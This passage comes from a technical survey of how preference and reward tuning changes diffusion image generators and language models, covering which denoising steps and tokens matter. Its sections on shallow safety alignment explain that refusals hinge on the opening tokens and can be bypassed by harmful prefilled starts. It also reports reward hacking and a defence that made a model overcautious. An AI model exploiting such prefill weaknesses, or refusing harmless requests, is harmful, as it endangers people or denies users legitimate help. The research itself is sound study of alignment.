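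A KL penalty limits this loss, and so does LoRA scaling, which multiplies the adapter's weights by a number below one. Jena and colleagues object that both restrain every step equally, but should restrain early steps strongly, when the kind of picture is still undecided, and late steps weakly. A KL penalty is also hard to tune, because the strength that produced good images with SDXL failed with the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each new setting took 32 GPU hours of training.

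Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), works during generation. It starts with the base model's predictions and gradually shifts to the tuned model's, at a rate the user can adjust. They applied it to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL tuned with DRaFT on PickScore or HPSv2. AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than the KL penalty or LoRA scaling. In a user study, its pictures were rated more varied than those of the DRaFT models, higher in quality, and closer to the prompt.

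AIG uses the base model at the steps where P-GRAFT uses the tuned one, but the two results are compatible. Early steps decide the composition, so whether to tune them depends on whether a developer wants to correct the composition or preserve its variety. In P-GRAFT's reverse test, using the base model for the first quarter of the steps kept 80% of the gain in prompt matching, but using it for the first half kept only 35%. The loss would probably be smaller for a reward that depends more on finish. Anyone who wants both better prompt matching and more diversity could therefore start with a short base stage, though the reverse test did not measure diversity.

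*RefMix* (2026) switches abruptly from the base model to the tuned model and reports the same trade-off, in which a longer base stage generally gives more diversity but a lower reward. It also makes some of its training pictures this way. A tuned model that always draws one kind of scene isn't trained to finish others, and starting with the base model can lead it to scenes it would no longer reach by itself. These mixed pictures take the same number of denoising steps as ordinary ones. Beyler and Bach's heavier penalty on early changes serves a similar purpose during training, as does iADD's choice of which steps to train.

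### Adjusting the strength of tuning at every step

Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, blend the base and tuned models with the same weight λ throughout generation. Both models predict a Gaussian for the next state. When the two have the same variance, the blend has the mean

(1 − λ) · base mean + λ · tuned mean

The blend is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. If the tuned model was trained with a KL penalty weight of β, the blend approximates a model trained with β/λ, without the 336 GPU hours that each new version of SDXL would take. However, it needs both networks at every step.

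Manujith and colleagues tuned SDXL at six values of β between 500 and 10,000 and compared each model with blends meant to imitate it. The blend made from the β = 2,000 model to imitate β = 5,000 (λ = 0.4) had a PickScore of 0.2312, against 0.2311 for the model trained at β = 5,000. This close match is limited evidence for blending, because all the models from β = 1,000 upwards scored between 0.2308 and 0.2314. Imitating stronger tuning worked less well. For β = 500 (λ = 4), the blend scored 0.2243 and the trained model 0.2273. Blending can also partly undo reward hacking. In their examples, mixing the base model back into the overtuned β = 500 model restored lost detail and style.

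Blending step by step only approximates the ideal model, and the error comes from steps where the outcome is still uncertain. In the theory section's example, one unfinished image always leads to a score of 0.5 and the other leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. At β = 0.25, the ideal model favours the second image by a factor of 3.76. Blending that model half and half with the base model reduces the factor to √3.76 = 1.94, but the ideal model for β = 0.5 would favour the second image by a factor of only 1.54. The blend matches the ideal model once an image's score is settled, so it is least accurate early in generation, when the composition is still being decided.

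Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, blend several models, each tuned for one reward. They prove that the blend is exact under a different objective, in which each step maximises the improvement in the expected final reward, assuming that the base model will finish the picture, minus a KL penalty. Expected rewards add up, so the ideal model for a weighted sum of rewards is a weighted blend of the ideal models for each one. This blend differs from the ideal model for finished pictures, except when tuning is weak.

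A constant λ is useful for making tuning stronger or weaker overall, but it changes composition, texture and diversity together and doesn't show which steps matter. To change one of these more than the others, a developer would have to vary λ during generation, as AIG does, or blend several models, giving the one tuned for composition more weight early and the one tuned for finish more weight late.

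### Pushing each step towards a higher score

Generation can also be steered without any tuned model. Reward-Guided Sampling, from Feng and colleagues, uses the registers that predict a picture's final score from its noisy state. Because the prediction is differentiable, the program can work out which small change to the unfinished image would raise the score fastest. After each ordinary step, it adds a push in that direction:

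next state = ordinary next state + α · (size of the ordinary step) · (direction of the push)

The strength α is 0.30 while t is above 0.8. It then drops to 0.05 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium or 0.10 on FLUX.1-dev, and to zero once t reaches 0.2. Feng and colleagues turn it off then because they expect late pushes to help little and distort fine details.

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with registers trained to predict HPSv3. MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA are automatic measures of image quality that the guidance did not use.

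| Method | HPSv3 | ImageReward | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.55 | 1.183 | 73.2 | 0.694 |
| Pushes of the same relative size in another direction | 8.50 | 1.214 | 74.1 | 0.720 |
| Reward-Guided Sampling | 10.70 | 1.347 | 75.0 | 0.728 |
| Tuning the model with the same registers | 11.57 | 1.336 | 74.9 | 0.726 |

Guidance achieved 71% of the HPSv3 gain from tuning with the same registers. On FLUX.1-dev it achieved 46%, raising the score from 9.89 to 11.03. In the second row, the pushes follow the direction in which the prompt changes the network's prediction. These pushes did not improve HPSv3, so the register's direction matters for that score. But they did produce much of the improvement in the two quality measures, so that improvement depends less on the predicted preference.

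When guidance was limited to the first 18 of 42 steps, where t is above 0.8, the method kept about 80% of its HPSv3 gain, and generation took 1.34 times as long as without guidance instead of 1.80 times. The early steps probably account for so much of the gain partly because the schedule makes guidance strongest there. If the network's velocity has about the same size throughout, those 18 steps supply two-thirds of the total guidance. They still seem more effective for the amount of guidance they supply, but only modestly, since two-thirds of the guidance produced about 80% of the gain.

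Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Doubling the guidance strength in the middle steps raised HPSv3 only from 10.34 to 10.44 and lowered CLIP-IQA from 0.730 to 0.712. Feng and colleagues did not test middle-only or late-only guidance of equal total size, which would be a fairer comparison.

Early guidance seems worthwhile for changing composition, especially for a user who wants to try several rewards without training a model for each. It is less suited to changing texture because it isn't applied in the final steps. Its effect on diversity is unclear because the experiments measured how far guidance moved the pictures as a whole, but not how varied they remained.

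### Keeping only the most promising pictures

Progressive Seed Pruning, from Guimarães and Perona, changes neither the model nor its steps. This is the early selection described in the previous section, which cuts eight pictures to four after a quarter of the steps. A second cut after half leaves two, which run to the end, and the one with the higher score wins. Measured in complete generations, the cost is

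8 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 4

which is the same as finishing four pictures and choosing the best. On SDXL, pruning took 13.7 seconds, against 12.5 for best-of-four and 23.9 for best-of-eight.

With ImageReward as the guide, GenEval accuracy on SDXL was 52.9% for a single picture, 62.9% for best-of-four and 64.5% with pruning. On the stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, best-of-four and pruning tied at 74.7%. People judged that 84.1% of this model's pictures made with pruning matched their prompts, against 83.1% for best-of-four. Most of the benefit comes from choosing among several pictures, and early pruning adds a little more.

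Choosing among starting noises can help as much as tuning. SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO scored 58.1% on GenEval when it made one picture per prompt, less than the untuned model scored with pruning. Pruning had an advantage in this comparison because it used four times as much computing time per prompt. The tuned model with pruning scored highest, at 66.7%, so the benefits of tuning and selection evidently don't fully overlap.

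Because the sampler is deterministic, the base model would have made every surviving picture from the same noise without pruning. Pruning can therefore safely improve composition if the model already draws good ones some of the time, but it cannot supply a layout or texture that the model never produces. To select for texture, a user should prune later or compare finished pictures. Selection also narrows the range of results, as it does in GRAFT. A user who wants variety can keep several survivors or prune less.

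## Which tokens change when a language model is tuned

A language model outputs an exact probability for every possible next token, so researchers can check where a tuned model differs from its base model. They have repeatedly found that the two agree at most positions in a response and that the differences cluster near the beginning. Even one early change can alter the rest of the answer, because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

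### Scoring the same text with both models

The measurement uses a fixed prompt and response. At each position in the response, the untuned and tuned models both receive the prompt and all the earlier tokens, and each outputs its probabilities for the next token. The researcher records how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, adds the next token from the fixed response, and repeats the comparison. Both models therefore always have the same context, regardless of what either would have written.

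Some studies measure the gap between the tuned and base models' next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is in nats when the logarithms are natural. Others measure how high the tuned model's most likely token ranks in the base model's predictions.

Studies also differ in whether the tuned model wrote the text. When it did, the per-token KL divergences add up, on average, to the divergence between whole responses, as explained in the theory section. This doesn't hold for text from elsewhere, because it may contain passages that the tuned model would almost never write.

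### When the first token settles the answer

Suppose a base model responds to a harmful request either with a refusal that starts with "I" or with an answer that starts with "Sure". The probability of a refusal is 0.5 before tuning and 0.99 afterwards. Once the first token is in place, both models continue in exactly the same way. The KL divergence at the first token is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

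Given the same first token, both models assign the same probabilities to every later token, so the KL divergence at those tokens is zero. The change at the first token still changes the whole answer, because the base model complies half the time and the tuned model one time in a hundred. Comparing only the fiftieth tokens of many responses, without the text before them, would give the same 0.64 nats as at the first token, provided that the fiftieth token revealed which kind of answer it came from.

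Per-token divergence shows where the choice between two answers occurs, which may be far from the content people care about. For example, annotators may prefer a refusal because the other answer gives dangerous instructions 200 tokens in, but the tuned model avoids those instructions by changing its first token. Similarly, rewarding brightness in Beyler and Bach's experiment changed which digits the model drew.

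The location also depends on how the base model usually responds. If it always began by restating the request in ten tokens, the 0.64 nats would appear at the eleventh token, even though the preference and the change in behaviour would be the same.

The size of the change depends on the measure. Swapping the two models in the formula gives a divergence of 1.61 nats. A measure based on rank might show no change, since the refusal was already one of the base model's two most probable openings.

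### Greetings, connectives and disclaimers

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-Chat respond to 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and looked up each token's rank in the base model. They called a position unshifted if the base model also ranked the token first, marginal if it ranked the token second or third, and shifted if it ranked the token lower. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. In a comparison of three pairs of models of this size, they reported a shifted share of 5% to 7%.

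Most of the tokens that shifted set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and the start of "Remember". Words of apology and refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", also shifted often. Factual content mostly did not shift; in an answer about a dog breed, for example, the name "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length stayed the same. The differences between the models also shrank as the response went on, and soon after the fifth token the tuned model's choice was, on average, among the base model's top five.

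Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model. In support, they showed that a strong base model could match or beat some tuned models on their tests when its prompt included a few well-written example answers. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, later tried to measure how much of tuning is restyling. They found that restyling accounts for a significant part, especially in safety tasks, but that tasks requiring reasoning and an understanding of context depend on deeper changes.

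Small shifts in later tokens are weak evidence that tuning is superficial, because the base model is continuing an opening that the tuned model generated. Given "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can produce the right answer, but it might not have started answering without that opening. Comparing ranks also misses some changes, since a token whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.99 can rank first in both models and so count as unshifted.

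These results are also weak evidence about human preferences in particular. Two of the three tuned models were tuned only to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the third, Llama-2-Chat, had both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The shifts therefore combine the effects of learning to be an assistant with those of learning what people prefer.

*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It applied DPO with safety data to three models that take both images and text, and examined the five tokens with the highest KL divergence. In the more capable models, these tokens had more to do with format. DPO also improved safety less in these models, and made the results worse in the newest one. The focus on format could mean that these models had little else to learn from preference tuning, or that they failed to learn what they should have. The trend itself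 is uncertain because the paper tested only three models, all from different families.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safety training undone wrote the answers. For both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

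The base models could already complete a refusal when given its first words. Without a required opening, they gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma). When the response had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had learned to continue refusals from examples in their training text, so tuning can achieve most of its effect by making the opening more likely. The tuned Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

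The two studies found similar patterns using nearly opposite tests. Lin and colleagues gave a base model the start of a tuned model's answer and checked whether the two models then predicted the same next token. Qi and colleagues tested whether a tuned model still differs from the base model partway through an answer that the tuned model would hardly ever give. It differs so little there that its refusals are fragile when a response begins with something other than a refusal.

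To fix this, they trained the tuned Llama model further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example response was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They also trained the model on ordinary requests with its own earlier answers, to preserve its other behaviour. Afterwards, the KL divergence was much higher at the later tokens of harmful answers, and the model's refusals were more robust. Its win rate against a reference model on general requests fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

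The earlier example helps explain why ordinary tuning doesn't produce this deeper change by itself. The tuned model there complies in only 1% of its responses, so an extra 2 nats of divergence at a later token of the harmful answer would add just 0.02 nats to the average for whole responses. The KL penalty therefore hardly discourages the change, but the reward hardly encourages it either, since at most 1% of responses could improve. The change would also barely show up in a measurement on the tuned model's own responses, even though it matters a great deal in the rare cases where a response starts badly.

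### Why the later tokens get so little training

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this reasoning into a proof. In place of the expected reward V from the theory section, it uses the expected harm of a partial response. The training signal at a token is then the covariance, over the possible next tokens, between two quantities:

- the expected harm after that token
- the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more likely

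If no choice of next token changes the expected harm, the covariance is zero. In the refusal example, the first token determines the harm, so the later tokens add nothing to the average gradient. Young also shows that, under weak tuning, a token's KL divergence is limited by how much of the variance in harm it accounts for, which agrees with the variance rule in the theory section.

The proof assumes that each position has its own parameters, but all positions in a real language model share the same weights. It also covers only training on the model's own responses, whereas supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually use fixed examples.

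In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation for training on fixed examples. They argue that once a refusal has begun, the base model already assigns high probability to the rest of it, so training has little left to correct. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token in a given refusal rose sharply after the first few positions. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also point to a training signal that weakens at later positions in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*.

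But it levelled off at around 0.5, while the theorem assumes a value close to 1. Lyu and colleagues point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do. That still leaves a lot for training to correct. The model may learn nothing new about whether to refuse from the later tokens of a refusal, but it can still learn a particular wording from them.

### Moving the decision to a later token

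If divergence marks where a model chooses between answers, moving the choice should move the divergence. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on whole conversations. In the simpler of two versions, the reward was 1 if the decision in the last turn matched the known nature of the conversation and some reply followed, and 0 otherwise.

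Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave safe replies an average of 66.3% of the time across five tests with the new format alone, and 90.4% after this training. The model also became overcautious, refusing 20.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 8.0%.

When both models used the new format, the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and then declined, instead of being concentrated at the first few tokens as before. The same kind of model can therefore change most at the start of its response or later, depending on how its designers arrange the response.

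The evidence for the exact position of the peak is less direct. Ma, Liu and colleagues scored responses that the original model had written without the new format, so the scored text had no decision line. They took the position of the decision from other responses, in which the models did use the format. The peak therefore lies where a decision would usually fall.

A second experiment tested the decision's effect more directly. For 104 conversations, the researchers wrote the assessment and decision themselves and let the model generate only the reply. Even the untrained models were safe every time when the decision was to refuse. They became much less safe when it was to comply, but the trained models remained far safer.

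Training had evidently changed the replies too, although the KL curve faded after the decision. This is surprising for the version whose reward ignored the reply's content, because by Young's argument, tokens after the decision should have received almost no training signal. The change probably spread from the decision to the reply through the shared weights. A KL curve measured on one set of texts can miss such a change if it only appears in other contexts.

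### Reasoning models trained on correct answers

Many recent language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two such models, both tuned from Qwen2.5-32B. The reward was correctness, not human preference, so the results bear on preference tuning only by analogy. But the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning unusually well, because the tuning started from the base model without a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning.

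They compared each tuned model with its base model on the tuned model's own solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. At each token position, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of the base and tuned models from an even mixture of the two and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO and more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty and allows larger updates, which may be why it changed more positions.

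Part of this agreement could come from the measurement. For each model, Meng and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens, stopping once their total probability reached 0.7. If a token has a probability of 0.75 in one model and 0.99 in the other, it is the only token left in both, and the measured divergence is zero. But they found similar results with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions, so most positions seem to change very little.

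On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a solution, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual solutions were much less regular, with large changes scattered throughout. The word at a position was a poor predictor of whether that position had changed. "The" was one of the most common tokens at changed positions, but most occurrences of it had hardly changed.

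Where the models differed, the tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, it was also the base model's top token. Under Lin and colleagues' categories, most of these changed positions would therefore be unshifted or marginal.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, and divergence was higher throughout the response. This fits the training objectives, because supervised fine-tuning rewards copying the example closely at every token, whereas a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on wording that leaves the answer unchanged.

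### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the few changed positions matter, Meng and colleagues let one model write a solution but took the next token from the other wherever the two diverged by more than a set threshold. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME problems. It counts only replacements that changed the token.

| Model that writes | Model that supplies replacements | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
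|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing a small share of the tokens was enough to give the base model the full benefit of tuning, or to remove that benefit from the tuned model. The base model's replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, but they led to wrong solutions.

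Some of this follows from the design, because the rule replaces tokens exactly where the models disagree, so with enough replacements the mixed text has to resemble the other model's work. The change in accuracy as replacements were added is more informative. The researchers limited the number of replacements, made them from the start of the solution until they reached the limit, and then let the first model finish alone. The first few replacements already had a measurable effect, but accuracy kept changing gradually as the limit rose, whereas it would have levelled off almost at once if only the opening mattered.

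This differs from the refusal example, where one token decides the outcome. A long solution can go wrong at many points, much like the critical windows Li and colleagues found at different places in different responses. Preferences about tone or helpfulness might also depend on many small choices, but an experiment with a reward for correctness can't show whether they do.

It is also unclear whether the tokens that change most are the best ones to train on. Meng and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with extra weight on the tokens that recent updates had changed most. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. When they favoured the tokens that had changed least, it rose to 44.9%.

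## Training language models on part of a response

The tokens that change most when a language model is tuned may not be the best ones to train on. As with images, researchers can test this directly by computing the loss on only part of the output and comparing the resulting models. Some use only the beginning of each response, while others use the tokens the model was uncertain about, anywhere in the response.

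### Cutting responses short

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in every preference pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and kept the original label. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small language model, on the shortened pairs and used RewardBench to measure how often each reward model scored the better of two responses higher.

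| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The first half was also enough in SHP, where people wrote the responses. Language models wrote the responses in the first three datasets, so those results alone could not rule out that the pattern was a by-product of how such models write.

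Scores in individual categories changed more than the totals, in both directions. With RLHFlow, the improvement at 50% comes almost entirely from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while ordinary chat and safety fell slightly. With Skywork, training on the first 40% raised reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0% but lowered ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4%. The shortened data probably improved reasoning by removing some misleading cue that the models had learned from full responses, rather than by teaching them to check answers, since half a solution often lacks the final answer.

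Qi, Qiu and colleagues also tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork pairs. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The win rate, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 21.5% before tuning and 24.9% after training on full responses. Training on only the first part of each response gave 25.2% with the first half, 24.9% with 40%, 23.5% with a third and 21.1% with a quarter. With 805 prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by a point or two. Training on the first half therefore matched training on full responses here, but the test is too small to show that it was better.

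In another experiment, a DPO-tuned model wrote the first tokens of each response and the pre-DPO model wrote the rest, much as P-GRAFT switches models partway through generating an image. For the same KL divergence, this gave a higher reward than blending the two models in the same proportion at every token. But using the tuned model only where the two models' predictions diverged strongly, at any position, also beat constant blending. The benefit may therefore come from concentrating the change on a few tokens, whether or not they are early.

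### Why half a response can be enough

Length bias remains after this kind of truncation. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, their first halves have 200 and 100, so a reward model can still learn to favor longer responses. Cutting every response off after the same number of tokens would remove this cue from most pairs.

Noisy endings could also explain the results. The rejected response may have the better ending, just as a well-composed picture may have a badly drawn leg. Dropping the endings removes some of these misleading comparisons. But Qi, Qiu and colleagues compared training on full responses only with training on their beginnings. If training on the last half worked equally well, the preference signal would be spread throughout the response, and any half might be enough.

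The beginning of a response may also predict the rest. A confused first paragraph often leads to a wrong conclusion, so a reward model can learn to predict preferences from the first paragraph even if the annotators were judging the conclusion. Probes of unfinished images have the same problem. To separate the effect of the opening from that of the ending, researchers could join strong openings to weak endings, and weak openings to strong endings, and ask people which they prefer.

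The DPO result is less open to this objection because it shows that training on the first half improves the model's complete answers. But it does not show that people cared mainly about the first half, because a better first half can lead to a better second half, and the update also changes the weights that generate later tokens.

### Giving later tokens less weight

Instead of cutting responses, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, gradually reduce the weight of later tokens. Their version of the DPO loss is

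loss = −log σ( β · [Σ_t γ^t · (log-ratio of the winner's token t) − Σ_t γ^t · (log-ratio of the loser's token t)] )

where γ is the decay and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. The idea came partly from Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), who emphasised the early denoising steps when tuning an image generator. With γ = 0.98, counting from the start of the response, the weight at token 100 is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

and at token 200 it is about 0.02. In a long response, the first 100 tokens have 87% of the total weight. At token 100, a decay of 0.95 would leave a weight of only 0.006, and a decay of 0.99 would leave 0.37.

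In the main comparison, each of three models wrote five responses to every prompt, and a reward model chose the best and worst as the training pair. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. All runs with decay used β = 0.1.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 47.6% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 49.9% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
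| γ = 0.95 | 51.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| γ = 0.97 | 50.5% | 59.3% | 58.7% |
| γ = 0.98 | 53.5% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| γ = 0.99 | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| γ = 1.01 | 38.3% | 48.1% | 48.1% |

With γ = 0.98, the gain over DPO is 5.9 to 8.8 points when both methods use the same β, but only 2.7 to 4.8 points when DPO uses β = 0.01. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, the gain is 3.3 to 9.7 points at the same β and ranges from −1.3 to 2.1 points when DPO uses β = 0.01.

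The comparison with β = 0.01 matters because Shao and colleagues start the decay at the beginning of the prompt. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the first response token has a weight of 0.13, and the weights of all later tokens are scaled down by the same factor of 0.13. This is equivalent to lowering β from 0.1 to 0.013. Starting the decay at the response instead still beat DPO, but by less, so some of the improvement probably comes from a weaker penalty for changing the model rather than from favouring early tokens.

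The poor results for γ = 1.01 may be due to a much stronger penalty rather than to the emphasis on later tokens. By token 500 the weight is about 145, as if β were 14.5. The loss then flattens out after a very small change to the model, which would explain why all three scores stayed within two points of the untuned models. A fairer test would favour late tokens but keep the total weight the same.

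Results with other weightings suggest that later tokens do contribute. Gemma scored 54.7% when trained on only the opening tokens with equal weight, well below the 59.7% for gradual exponential decay. Weights that fall as a power of the position, which leave more weight on tokens far into a long response, scored 57.7%, but they did better than exponential decay on Arena-Hard, with 71.2% against 66.4%.

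Human judges also preferred the model with decay. In 200 comparisons of Gemma's answers to AlpacaEval prompts, four people chose it 116 times and the DPO model 48 times, with 36 ties.

Shao and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for decay, based on how much worse a tuned model can be than the ideal one. For a response of H tokens, with rewards of at most R per token in either direction, the limit is

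2R(H − S) + 2R · d · S²

where S is the sum of the weights γ^t and d is the average distance between the two models' next-token probabilities. Decay lowers S, which ignores more of the later rewards but also reduces the effect of the model's errors. If d is 0.01, the limit is lowest at S = 50, which corresponds to γ = 0.98 in a long response.

But this argument does not show that early tokens matter more, because it allows the same maximum reward at every token. The guarantee is also weak, because for 500 tokens the limit at S = 50 is 950R, and no two models can differ by more than 1,000R anyway. The case for decay therefore depends on the experiments.

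### Choosing tokens by uncertainty

Position is only a rough guide to where a model makes an important choice. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In mathematical solutions by Qwen3-8B, about half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was almost certain of them. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The most uncertain tokens included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "thus", which often begin a new step in an argument.

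They then trained models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, computing the loss on all tokens or only on the most uncertain 20% in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | All tokens | Most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only the other 80% worked much worse. This is partly expected, because a token whose probability is already near 1 produces almost no gradient. Leaving those tokens out helped the larger models, which is more surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that it kept the models producing a wider range of solutions during training. If so, the improvement does not show exactly which tokens determined the answer.

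A token can also be uncertain without being important, for example when a model could equally well write "big" or "large". Meng and colleagues found similar gains whether they favoured the most-changed or the least-changed tokens, which is another reason not to treat success in training as proof that a method has found the decisive tokens.

These experiments used correctness as the reward, but *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to preference pairs. It starts from SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability and does not need a base model for comparison. ConfPO averages only over tokens whose probability is below the mean for the response. On both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, it did better than training on every token.

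In one example, the task is to sort the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and then give the first number in the new list. The rejected response sorts them incorrectly and gives 1 as the first number. ConfPO selects this final "1" for training, whereas truncation would remove it. But the incorrect order appears near the beginning, so a reward model could reject the response even without its conclusion.

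Yoon and colleagues chose unlikely tokens because these tend to have larger gradients, so training on them can change the model more. But an unlikely token may just be an unusual word that has little to do with the preference. *GAW-PO* (2026) tries to account for this by reducing the penalty on tokens in a rejected response where it would probably interfere with preferred behaviour. It selects these tokens by their estimated effect, not their position.

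*TokenRatio* (2026) instead turns the label for a whole response into a preference at every token. This gives the model a training signal throughout the response but carries the same risk as copying an image's label to every denoising step.

### Language models that generate by denoising

Masked diffusion language models have both token positions and denoising steps. They start with every token in the response masked. At each step, the network predicts all the masked tokens, and the sampler usually keeps the most confident predictions. A word at the end of the response can therefore appear before one at the beginning.

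Training on only some of the denoising steps saves computation. An ordinary language model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished response in one pass, but a diffusion language model needs a separate pass for each denoising step because the visible text changes every time.

Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, train on the steps with the highest average entropy. They prove that the error from leaving out steps is at most

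B · (largest advantage) · Σ (entropy of each omitted step)

where B limits how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. Omitting low-entropy steps is therefore safe, but a high-entropy step may still have little effect on the reward.

With the same number of training steps per response, choosing by entropy led to faster learning and a higher final reward than choosing evenly spaced or random steps. Kunde and colleagues also checked how closely the gradient from eight of 128 steps matched the gradient from all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the cosine similarity was 0.72 for steps chosen by entropy, 0.25 for evenly spaced steps and 0.24 for random ones. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction.)

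If the gradients from all steps were equal in size and unrelated in direction, any eight steps would give a similarity of √(8/128) = 0.25 to the full gradient, almost exactly the result for the evenly spaced steps. The high-entropy steps give a much higher similarity because they contribute far more of the full gradient. But some of that contribution may be noise, since the eight-step and full gradients came from the same sample of responses.

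The chosen steps were spread over the whole process but were slightly more common near the middle. The sampler fills in the easiest tokens first, so the model is confident at the early steps, and by the late steps the surrounding text leaves few options. A sampler that filled in tokens in another order could change where the chosen steps are most common.

Kunde and colleagues also tried giving each step its own credit. To estimate the reward from an unfinished response, they filled in all its missing tokens at once, much as a clean-image prediction estimates the finished picture. This raised LLaDA's accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 82.4% to 85.2%, but lowered it on GSM8K from 86.1% to 85.0%. They suggest that a partly solved puzzle is a better guide to the outcome than an unfinished chain of reasoning.

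*Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) favors steps where the model has low confidence. It scores each step by the average of −log p over the tokens that the sampler fills in, where p is the probability the model gave to the token. It then draws 16 of about 256 steps, with uncertain steps more likely to be drawn. In the paper's measurements, confidence was nearly interchangeable with entropy, so the two papers use almost the same signal.

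On MATH500, which has harder problems, the complete method raised LLaDA's accuracy from 36.4% to 43.8% and that of another model, Dream, from 38.0% to 48.6%, with responses of up to 256 tokens. These gains cannot all come from the choice of steps, because the method also changes what the model learns at each step. It trains on all the finished response's masked tokens that the model gives a probability of at least 0.2, rather than only on the next tokens to be filled in.

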